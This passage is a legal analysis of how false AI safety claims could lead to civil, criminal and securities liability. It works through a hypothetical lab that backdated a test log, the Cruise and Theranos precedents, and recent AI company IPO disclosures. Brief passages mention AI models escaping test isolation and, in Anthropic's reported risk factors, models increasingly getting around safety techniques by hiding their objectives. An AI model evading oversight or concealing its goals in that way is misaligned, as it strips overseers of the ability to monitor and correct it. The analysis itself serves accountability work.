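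For example, the groups cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has estimated a roughly 25% risk that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's amended share registration, in which the company warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. They allege that the companies cannot reliably control their systems but keep making them more powerful, and they say the companies "must be stopped".

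Honest disclosure would not be a defense to this claim. Even if Lab A had admitted in its system card that the outside tests were incomplete, the nonprofits could still have sued it for building the model. Their suit also gives companies another reason to say little about safety, because a frank warning may be used as evidence against them.

Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, who cannot collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, so they are asking only for an injunction. The 2004 change also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits may meet that condition, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's supreme court accepted that an organization can suffer such a loss by diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice.

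They may find it harder to persuade a judge to grant what they want. California courts can decline to hear unfair competition claims that would require them to settle complex questions of policy. The companies could argue that whether to allow frontier AI development is such a question and that legislators should decide it. Bonta's deception claim is much easier for a court to handle, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said with what it did.

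### What the court must decide

OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss Bonta's case by arguing that the company broke no law even if every allegation is true. The judge would then have to decide whether the assurances could be commercial speech and whether a series of escapes during testing could be a public nuisance. *Kasky* reached the California Supreme Court at this stage, before anyone had presented evidence. OpenAI might also try to move the case to federal court. It tried this with Florida's suit, but a federal judge sent that suit back to state court.

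If the case continues, the state will have to produce OpenAI's assurances and compare each one with the facts on the day OpenAI made it. For example, "We test our models in isolated environments" might be accurate even though the isolation later failed, while "We monitor every test continuously" would be false if nobody was watching. The state would also have to identify the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke and show that the company had told people it was following them. Without such a statement, the breach might still be evidence of careless testing, but not of deception. A judge would decide the unfair competition claim, since the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under this law.

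The case was still at an early stage in late November. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, but he announced no new filing. The two sides could settle before a judge decides any of these questions. Nike settled with Kasky in 2003, agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories, and no court decided whether Nike's statements about its workers were true.

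## What if safety records are falsified or the government is lied to?

The laws discussed so far mostly lead to civil penalties and court orders. Falsifying a safety record or lying to a public agency can also be a crime, and individuals can go to prison for it. The employee who backdated Lab A's test record may have committed a crime before the company published anything.

Prosecutors would have to prove what somebody knew and intended. For most federal crimes they would also need a connection to a federal agency, and Congress has not required AI developers to report their safety tests to one. In the closest precedent, the robotaxi company Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines and penalties after omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a woman along a street.

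### New York's crime of falsifying business records

Under Article 175 of New York's Penal Law, a person who acts "with intent to defraud" commits a misdemeanor by making a false entry in a business's records, altering or deleting a true entry, or leaving out a true entry they know they have a duty to make.

A business record is any writing or computer data that an enterprise keeps "for the purpose of evidencing or reflecting its condition or activity". Lab A keeps its test log to show which tests took place and when, so the log is a business record, and the backdated completion date is a false entry in it. The system card is less clearly a business record because Lab A wrote it to inform the public, but prosecutors could rely on the log alone.

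Intent to defraud is harder to prove, although New York courts interpret it broadly. The *Joint falsifying business records charge request* (2024), from Donald Trump's criminal trial, cites a 2007 ruling that "a general intent to defraud any person suffices". Prosecutors therefore don't have to identify a particular victim. The deception doesn't have to be about money either. In *People v. Kase* (1980), a case about false papers filed with the state's liquor regulator, an appeals court held that intent to frustrate the state's enforcement of its own laws was enough.

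If Lab A's employee changed the date so that customers or officials would believe the experts had finished, the employee probably intended to defraud them. A defense lawyer might argue that the employee only wanted to hide a missed deadline from a supervisor. The prosecution would then need other evidence of the employee's purpose, such as a message about the planned contents of the system card.

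Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone believed the false date or that it was material, so Lab A's best argument under consumer law, that its customers didn't care about weapons tests, would not help.

An employee who merely carried out a superior's orders, without personal benefit, has a defense. The superior can still be convicted, because the crime includes causing someone else to make a false entry.

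New York can generally prosecute only if part of the crime took place there. If Lab A's staff and records were all in San Francisco, California would probably have to bring the case instead. It has a similar law, which makes it a crime for officers, directors, agents and shareholders to falsify a corporation's records with intent to defraud.

### The "other crime" that makes it a felony

Falsifying business records becomes a felony if the person also intended to commit another crime, or to help or conceal one. The maximum prison term rises from 364 days to four years.

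Hiding a violation of the RAISE Act would almost certainly not count as hiding a crime, because New York's Penal Law defines a crime as a misdemeanor or a felony, and the RAISE Act provides only civil penalties for false statements. SB 53 also provides only civil penalties for them.

A civil violation can still matter indirectly, as the Trump case illustrates. In the State of New York's *Memorandum of law in opposition to Trump omnibus motions* (2023), prosecutors alleged that Trump had disguised the repayment of hush money as a legal expense. At trial, they argued that he did this to conceal a violation of a state election law, which makes it a misdemeanor to conspire to promote a candidate "by unlawful means". Such broad wording can cover breaches of other laws, including civil ones, but no similar misdemeanor covers AI safety.

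The trial judge upheld the indictment (Merchan, *Decision and Order*, 2024), and in May 2024 a jury convicted Trump on 34 felony counts. Trump denies wrongdoing, and higher courts may yet narrow the felony or throw out the conviction. On 5 November 2026, his lawyers told a state appeals court that the jury had received flawed instructions (CBS News, *Trump's lawyers argue for his criminal conviction in "hush money" case to be overturned*). On 23 November, a federal appeals court gave him another way to challenge the conviction (Associated Press, *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path*, 2026).

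Prosecutors could try a simpler theory against Lab A, based on false advertising. New York makes it a misdemeanor to promote a product with a false or misleading advertisement, unless the advertiser shows that it did not make the false statement knowingly or recklessly. If Lab A repeated its claim in a launch announcement meant to sell subscriptions, and the employee backdated the log to support it, false advertising could be the other crime. The theory would be weaker if the claim appeared only in the system card, which is less obviously an advertisement.

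A case against a banker is more similar to one over a false safety report. According to the practice guide *Indictment or information charging falsification of business records* (2023), prosecutors could properly charge an officer of a bank holding company with felony falsification of business records over forms filed with the Federal Reserve and New York's banking regulator. The forms allegedly left out material information to conceal a fraud and criminal violations of the state's Banking Law. Because some violations of that law are crimes, falsifying a record to hide them can be a felony. If legislators made it a misdemeanor to knowingly violate the RAISE Act, falsifying records to hide such a violation could be a felony too.

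New York prosecutors commonly bring felony charges for falsifying business records, and they do so over many kinds of conduct, according to *Survey of Past New York Felony Prosecutions for Falsifying Business Records* (Watt, Eisen and Goodman, 2023). Bringing the charge over an AI safety test would be new, however.

### False filings and corporate fines

New York has a separate crime for false documents given to the government. A person commits a misdemeanor by giving a public office a document they know to be false, expecting the office to keep it in its records. If they also intend to defraud the state, the crime is a felony.

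Lab A did not file its system card with anyone. But from January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to send risk summaries to New York's new AI office. An employee who knowingly put the false completion date in such a summary could be guilty of the misdemeanor, even without planning to defraud the state, but a colleague who copied the date from the log without knowing it was false would not be.

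Knowingly offering a false "instrument" for filing in a public office is a felony in California. The confidential summaries that SB 53 requires might count as instruments, since a state appeals court applied the term to false fishing logs in *People v. Powers* (2004).

Convicting the company is sometimes harder than convicting the employee. Under New York law, Lab A would be guilty of a misdemeanor if any employee committed it on the job and on the company's behalf. For most felonies, prosecutors must show that the board or a senior manager took part in, authorized or recklessly tolerated the crime.

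New York's standard fines for corporations are low. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 80.10* lists a maximum of $80,000 for a felony and $40,000 for a serious misdemeanor. Until October 2025 the limits were $10,000 and $5,000, unchanged since 1965, according to the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law* (2025). After a jury convicted two Trump Organization companies of tax fraud and related crimes in 2022, the judge fined them about $1.6 million, the maximum allowed.

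But a New York court can instead fine a company up to three times what it gained from the offense. If all of Lab A's $60 million counted as gain, the maximum fine would be $180 million, far more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act would allow for a single false statement.

Prosecutors would have to connect the money to the false entry. If a release committee approved the launch because the log showed completed tests, the connection is direct. If the managers had already decided to launch and the employee changed the log afterward to protect them, Lab A could argue that the money came from the early release, not the false entry.

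### Lying to a federal agency

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers false statements in matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, even if the speaker isn't under oath. The speaker must have known that the statement was false and that lying was unlawful. The statement must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision. The maximum prison term is normally five years.

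Publishing a false system card would probably not violate section 1001 just because federal officials might read it. Lab A would face much greater legal risk if it sent the card to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, while the center was evaluating the same model. The center might then skip its own biological tests, believing that outside experts had completed theirs.

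Softer wording could help Lab A more under section 1001 than under SB 53. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a similar law, which bans false statements made to influence banks and their regulators, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson had told a debt collector that he borrowed $110,000 from a bank when he had borrowed $219,000 in total. By the same reasoning, "Outside experts tested the model" might not be a false statement under section 1001.

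Section 1001 also prohibits concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require the person to have had a duty to disclose it. Car makers have such a duty. In 2015, prosecutors used section 1001 to charge General Motors with scheming to conceal material facts from a regulator, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. General Motors*. The company had hidden a defective ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. According to the department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, prosecutors deferred the case in return for the company forfeiting $900 million and accepting a monitor to review, among other things, its public statements about safety.

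### Falsifying records to obstruct an investigation

Section 1519 fits the backdated log more closely. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It applies to anyone who knowingly falsifies a record to "impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation or the administration of any other federal matter. The maximum prison term is 20 years.

The federal crime does not require an investigation to have started. If Lab A's employee expected the FTC to ask about the tests and changed the date to mislead it, the employee committed the crime as soon as the date was changed. The federal crime does not apply if the employee had only the public or California's Office of Emergency Services in mind.

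A company is generally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors don't need to show that a senior manager was involved. If an employee committed such a crime partly to help Lab A, the company could therefore be guilty even if its managers had been deceived too.

Senior employees can also be prosecuted personally. The Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer of Uber Sentenced to Three Years' Probation* describes how Joseph Sullivan covered up a data breach while the FTC was investigating Uber's security. A jury convicted him of two felonies in October 2022. The judge sentenced him to probation and a $50,000 fine, which suggests that the punishment for a cover-up may be far below the maximum.

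### Wire fraud and customers who got what they paid for

The wire fraud statute, section 1343, can apply even if no one lied to the government. It covers schemes to obtain money or property through material falsehoods sent by interstate electronic communication, such as statements on a website. The defendant must intend to defraud. The maximum prison term is normally 20 years.

Lab A might respond that it cheated nobody, because its customers paid for a working model and received one. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that defense in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Kousisis's company had won contracts to repair structures in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The court upheld his conviction because he had used the lie to obtain the contracts, even though the government received the repairs it had paid for.

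Prosecutors would still need to show that Lab A used its false claim to get customers' money and that the claim was material to those customers. As under consumer law, this would be easiest to show for business customers that had asked about the tests.

| Crime | What Lab A's staff must have done | State of mind | Maximum prison term | Maximum corporate fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, falsifying business records (misdemeanor) | Made a false entry in the company's records | Intent to defraud | 364 days | $40,000 or three times the gain |
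| New York, falsifying business records (felony) | The same | Intent to defraud and to commit, help or conceal another crime | 4 years | $80,000 or three times the gain |
| Section 1001 | Lied in a federal matter | Knowledge of the falsehood and that lying was unlawful | 5 years | $500,000 or twice the gain or loss |
| Section 1519 | Falsified a record | Intent to obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years | $500,000 or twice the gain or loss |
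| Section 1343 | Used a material lie to obtain money or property | Intent to defraud | 20 years | $500,000 or twice the gain or loss |

(The fines allow whichever amount is higher.)

### What Cruise left out of its reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

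According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees did not mention the dragging in a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the morning after the crash. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a report that was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash, but the report left out the dragging.

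Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report. It left out the dragging again in another report ten days after the crash. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video. Cruise still had to tell the truth in its report, even though it had sent the video.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, had to wait longer, until 19 October, for the full video. According to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), in a phone call on 3 October a Cruise employee told a commission analyst only that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman and contacted the company's remote staff.

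On 24 October Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with the regulators, including the full video. The commission called this claim misleading because Cruise had withheld the facts from it for 15 days. The blog post is the part of the case most similar to an AI company's public assurances, because it told the public about Cruise's openness rather than the safety of its cars.

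### What the omission cost Cruise

In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had provided a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. The charge closely follows the wording of section 1519. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, adopt a safety compliance program and report on it annually. In exchange, prosecutors deferred the case for three years but kept the right to revive it if Cruise broke the agreement.

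The fine equaled the standard federal maximum for a corporate felony. The Justice Department attributed its leniency to Cruise's cooperation, which included publishing the findings of an internal investigation, sharing privileged documents and making witnesses available. The employees Cruise identified as responsible no longer worked there.

The regulators imposed their own penalties:

| Authority | Amount | Other consequences |
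| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | $500,000 | Three-year deferred prosecution and a compliance program |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two years of closer oversight, which NHTSA could extend to three |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | New collision reports |

NHTSA's penalty also concerned other incomplete reports, and Cruise amended four of them. The agency required a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings.

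Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. In the commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), the judge asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. The commission accepted a modified settlement on 20 June 2024, according to its *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise would pay the $112,500 and called it the maximum. It was the maximum at that daily rate, but the commission had earlier raised the possibility of penalties of up to $100,000 per offense under another provision.

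The commission's rules can apply to a company that omits essential facts without intending to deceive, so the commission did not need to prove that Cruise meant to mislead it. The federal prosecutors charged a crime that requires intent, which Cruise admitted as part of the agreement.

The loss of its permits probably hurt Cruise more than the $2.1 million. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless testing permit on 24 October 2023, and with it went the company's authority to carry passengers without a driver. Its majority owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition. (Shareholders also sued, in a case that a later section compares with AI safety statements.)

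Most of the differences between Lab A and Cruise favor Lab A. Cruise had to report crashes to a federal agency that could demand its video, while Lab A has no comparable federal duty to report its tests. A woman had been seriously injured in Cruise's case, but nobody was hurt in Lab A's. American AI developers also generally don't need a permit to release a model, so a regulator could not respond to a false report by revoking one.

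### The False Claims Act

A company that sells AI to the federal government is also liable under the False Claims Act if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly uses a false record to support one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud.

A company that violates the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which the Justice Department set in 2025 at between $14,308 and $28,619. Private individuals can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and receive part of any money recovered. The Act is a civil law, but a separate statute makes some false claims a crime.

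Suppose a federal health agency pays Lab A $10 million for a year's access to its model, billed in 12 monthly invoices, under a contract that requires completed outside tests for biological weapons risk. If the tests were incomplete and a court found that the model was therefore worth only $8 million to the agency, the loss would be $2 million. Lab A would owe triple that amount, $6 million, plus up to about $343,000 in penalties. If the court found the model worthless to the agency without the tests, the tripled loss would be $30 million.

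The dispute would probably center on materiality. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic whose staff lacked the required qualifications. Her parents alleged that the clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, without disclosing this. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such a bill can be a false claim if the omission makes its description of the services misleading.

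But the court also called the materiality standard "demanding". A court must consider how the agency would probably have behaved, because it is not enough that the contract made the tests a condition of payment or that the agency could have refused to pay. If the agency kept paying in full after learning that the experts had never finished, this would be strong evidence that it did not care whether they did.

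Lab A's legal position would therefore depend on how the agency used the model. An agency that used it to study dangerous pathogens might well cancel the contract, while one that used it to summarize letters might not object. The government's case would be even weaker if the contract never mentioned the tests, unless officials had asked about them before signing.

The law is also weaker when the contract price is low. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a nominal $1. Damages are three times the government's loss, so a $1 loss would lead to only $3 in damages, and most of the liability would come from the penalty for each claim. States, including California and New York, have similar laws for claims for state money.

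### Perjury in the draft of SB 1047

California once considered treating some false safety assurances as perjury. The 8 April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to decide, before training a powerful model, whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make weapons that could cause mass casualties. A developer that concluded it could would have had to send a new state agency "a certification under penalty of perjury" explaining the basis for its conclusion.

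Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison. A prosecutor must prove that the signer willfully made a false statement on a material matter, but doesn't have to show it fooled anyone. An executive who certified that a model was safe on the grounds that outside experts had finished studying its design, knowing they had not, could have gone to prison even if the model turned out to be harmless.

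Honest mistakes would not have been perjury. The draft also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as complying with this part of the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other safety requirements. But if someone makes an unqualified statement without knowing whether it is true, California law treats it like a statement the person knows to be false. A careful executive would therefore have had reason to consult the outside experts before signing, and probably to add qualifications.

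However, the perjury clause would not have covered Lab A's actual lie. It applied to a certification made before training, while the experts tested a finished model. For some models, the draft required another certification around the time of release, with the methods and results of the developer's tests, but it did not expressly put that certification under penalty of perjury. It also did not extend perjury to system cards or other public statements.

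The rest of the draft was tougher on companies than SB 53 is. It allowed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to develop, excluding labor, the first penalty could have reached $50 million.

Some opponents warned that SB 1047 could send start-up founders to prison for misjudging a new technology. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, leaving only civil penalties, and Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. SB 53 does not require anyone to sign a safety framework, a system card or a confidential summary under penalty of perjury.

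## When is a false safety statement securities fraud?

A company commits securities fraud if it makes a false statement about AI safety that would matter to investors, and it knows the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is true. This applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. A company that sells shares to the public must also compensate buyers for a material error in its registration statement, even if the error was innocent. Its top executives and a majority of its directors must sign that statement, and investors can sue each of them over it.

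Investors would have a claim only if Lab A's share price fell when the truth about its tests came out, no matter how dangerous the model was. They could then claim hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the frontier AI statutes would probably cost the lab.

### What Rule 10b-5 covers

The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids material false statements and half-truths "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". The rule can apply to statements outside financial reports. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court considered a mining company's press release that played down a rich ore discovery. The court held that the rule covers statements made in a way reasonably calculated to influence investors. Lab A's system card could qualify, since investors might use it to judge whether a new model will sell.

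The Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that a private plaintiff must have bought or sold shares. Someone who kept their Lab A shares because of the system card could not sue.

The statement must also be material. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. That case concerned a shareholder vote, and the Supreme Court extended the test to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was discussing a merger, and then announced one. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

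Oddly, a risk of catastrophe may be too small to matter under the reasonable-investor test. Suppose Lab A has 500 million shares worth $100 each, or $50 billion in total, and its untested model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is $5 million, or one cent per share, which a reasonable investor might ignore. Investors would have better reasons to care about the customers Lab A could lose, the penalties it could owe, and the doubts a faked test log would raise about its managers.

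### Half-truths, opinions and hype

The 2024 decision in *Macquarie* barred private suits under Rule 10b-5 over pure omissions. The company in that case had a subsidiary that stored heavy fuel oil, and it had not told investors that a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel threatened this business. Its shares fell about 41% after it reported a drop in storage contracts. Investors could still sue under the rule over Lab A's half-truth that outside experts "tested" the model.

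The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" would expect the company to have consulted a lawyer. Likewise, an investor who reads "We judge the risk to be low" in a system card would expect the company to have done some testing. *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to claims under Rule 10b-5.

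Courts also dismiss fraud claims based on puffery. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a suit against the online lender Upstart. The court dismissed the phrase "fairly magical thing" as loose optimism about an AI model, but it let investors sue over the statement that the model had a "significant advantage" over ordinary credit scores, because evidence could show whether that was true. Lab A's statement that outside experts completed their tests is even easier to check.

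### Proving that the company knew

Investors must also prove scienter. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the facts in their complaint must make an inference of scienter "cogent and at least as compelling" as any innocent explanation. Federal law generally bars investors from demanding the company's records until a judge rules that the complaint is sufficient. Lab A's investors would therefore need the backdated log, or a witness who had seen it, before they could demand it from Lab A.

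The inference of scienter is strong if the managers who cut the tests short also approved the system card. If the card's writers trusted the log, investors must find someone else whose knowledge counts as Lab A's. When *Tellabs* returned to the appeals court in 2008, Judge Richard Posner wrote that investors could infer scienter without naming a guilty executive if, for example, General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. He reasoned that senior people who knew better must have approved so dramatic a claim. But senior people could more easily miss a false date in a test log.

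The employee who backdated the log might also be liable. Under *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), only someone with ultimate authority over a false statement can be liable for making it, which probably excludes this employee. But Rule 10b-5 also forbids deceptive schemes, and in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) the Supreme Court applied that part of the rule to a banker who had e-mailed his boss's statements to investors, knowing they were false. Faking a record to support a false claim could also count as part of a scheme.

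### Reliance and loss

Private investors must show that they relied on the false statement, and few of Lab A's shareholders would have opened the system card. *Basic* largely solved this problem by letting courts presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market. The court reasoned that the price of such shares reflects public information, including false statements, so anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly.

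The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price (*Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund*, 2014). In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the court added that a vague statement is less likely to have affected the price than a specific one. That would help Lab A if it had written only that it worked with experts "to keep our models safe".

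Investors must also show that the lie caused their loss. Under *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), paying an inflated price isn't enough. An investor who overpaid for Lab A's shares but sold them before the truth came out would normally have recovered the overpayment from the next buyer.

The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance, a loss or what caused it. It must still prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but it can also use section 17(a) of the Securities Act, parts of which require only negligence (*Aaron v. SEC*, 1980). If Lab A sold shares while the card was public, the SEC might win by showing that reasonable managers would have checked with the outside experts. It can seek disgorgement and a penalty as large as the company's gross gain from the violation.

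### Private companies are covered too

Rule 10b-5 applies whenever anyone buys or sells a private company's shares, even though the company can avoid registering them and publishing regular reports.

The blood-testing company Theranos was private. According to *The First Real Test*, a survey of technology cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that Theranos raised more than $700 million by claiming its own device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. In fact, it ran most samples on modified commercial machines. In 2018 its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She agreed to pay $500,000, return 18.9 million shares and stay out of senior corporate posts for ten years. In a separate criminal case, a judge sentenced her in 2022 to more than 11 years in prison.

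The first AI case likely to reach trial also involves a private company. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by saying that Nate's AI completed purchases without human help, when contractors in the Philippines and Romania placed the orders by hand. The authorities put the automation rate at "effectively zero". Saniger pleaded not guilty. In mid-2026 the civil and criminal cases were both at an early stage, and a status conference in the criminal case was set for 5 November.

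Other cases in the survey come closer to Lab A's lie about outside tests:

| Company | What the SEC alleged | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimwave, medical devices | The chief executive raised about $41 million, partly by falsely saying that federal regulators had approved a device | The SEC sued in 2023; prosecutors brought a related criminal case |
| Kubient, advertising software | The chief executive invented results for an AI fraud detector, and the company used them to sell shares to the public | He pleaded guilty to related criminal charges and received a year and a day in prison |
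| Nikola, electric trucks | The founder misled investors in tweets, interviews and a video of a truck that was really rolling downhill | Nikola agreed to pay $125 million; the founder received a presidential pardon in 2025 |

Quinn Emanuel expects such cases to continue, because the SEC's enforcement director has promised to go "back to basics" and focus on fraud in share offerings, accounting and disclosure. Investors also filed 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

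OpenAI is still private but is trying to raise up to $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If OpenAI lied to those investors about its safety tests, they could sue under Rule 10b-5. They probably couldn't use the presumption that share prices reflect public information, so each would have to show actual reliance. That may be easy for a large investor that asked about testing before investing.

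### Promises about future tests

Since 1995, federal law has given listed companies a safe harbor from private suits over forward-looking statements, which include management's plans. A company is protected if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could prevent it from coming true, or if investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

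Lab A's promise that outside experts "will complete tests before every release" could qualify for the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Several appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect even a forecast the speaker didn't believe. A listed company might therefore escape a securities suit over an insincere promise that would count as fraud under California's Civil Code. But the safe harbor doesn't cover the claim that experts "completed" their tests, because that claim is about the past.

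The safe harbor doesn't apply to cases brought by the SEC, to companies that don't yet file regular public reports, or to statements made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors know least about a company during its IPO. The company can still point to its warnings under an older, judge-made doctrine, but it has no statutory protection for a promise it didn't believe.

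### When a company sells shares to the public

A company generally can't hold an IPO until the SEC has declared its registration statement effective. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or half-truth, or left out a material fact that SEC rules required it to include. Unlike Rule 10b-5, Section 11 covers some pure omissions.

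Buyers don't have to prove scienter, and usually don't have to prove reliance. The Supreme Court has called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements" (*Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston*, 1983). If Lab A's registration statement also included its claim about completed tests, the lab could not defend itself by showing that everyone who worked on the document trusted the backdated log.

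Directors, executives who signed the registration statement, and the banks that underwrote the sale can avoid liability if they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have a reason to ask for the test log and call the outside experts, which no customer could do.

Buyers must be able to trace their shares to the registration statement (*Slack Technologies v. Pirani*, 2023). Tracing is simple while the only shares on the market come from the offering, but it becomes very difficult once employees and early investors start selling unregistered shares, because nobody can tell which shares a buyer received.

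New York's Martin Act of 1921 lets the state attorney general bring a civil suit over false statements made in selling securities within or from New York, without proving intent, reliance or loss. The act also covers private companies, and New York's highest court has allowed disgorgement under it. It can easily apply to a San Francisco developer, since the largest underwriters are in New York.

| Type of case | Proof of scienter | Proof of reliance | Proof of loss | Who can sue |
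| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 10b-5, private | Yes | Yes, but courts presume it in efficient markets | Yes | People who bought or sold |
| Rule 10b-5, SEC | Yes | No | No | The SEC |
| Section 11 | No | Usually no | A fall in price is enough unless the company proves another cause | Buyers who can trace their shares |
| Martin Act, civil | No | No | No | New York's attorney general |

### What Anthropic told investors

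Anthropic is now subject to all of these laws. In its pricing announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective on 18 November and that 980 million shares would go on sale at $83 each. Trading began the next day, and the sale was due to close on 20 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

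Anthropic described its governance on the cover of the S-1, the registration form it filed in October. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. An investor could check claims like these, but not the "commitment" to safety on the same page.

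In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Anthropic warned that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also said, as Nolan reported, that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could "undermine that work". It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

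Those warnings are unusually frank for a company selling shares, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic still played down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

Even if he is right, an investor would struggle to build a case on it. Chief executive Dario Amodei's public estimates of the risk were already part of the "total mix" of information, so a milder tone in the S-1 probably didn't mislead anyone about his views. A false statement about a particular safety practice would be a much stronger basis for a suit.

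Mowshowitz understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take the other steps in its proposal for pacing frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. If Anthropic later changed its mind, that would not make its description of these plans false. But if investors claim that Anthropic never meant to carry them out, it can't rely on the safe harbor, because it described them in an IPO.

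### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in its June 2026 IPO. It warned investors that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of xAI's chatbot, Grok, could produce exploitative images and misinformation, according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* reports that SpaceX also disclosed allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexualized images of children. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX told investors that several agencies were "actively investigating" and that it might lose access to some markets.

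SpaceX has also made it harder for investors to sue. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), law professor Mohsen Manesh explains that the company's bylaws bar shareholder class actions. Rule 10b-5 claims go to private arbitration, and Section 11 claims go to a Texas business court. Manesh thinks the class-action ban is legally stronger in arbitration, where federal law favors such bans. The SEC changed its position on mandatory arbitration in September 2025, according to the National Law Review.

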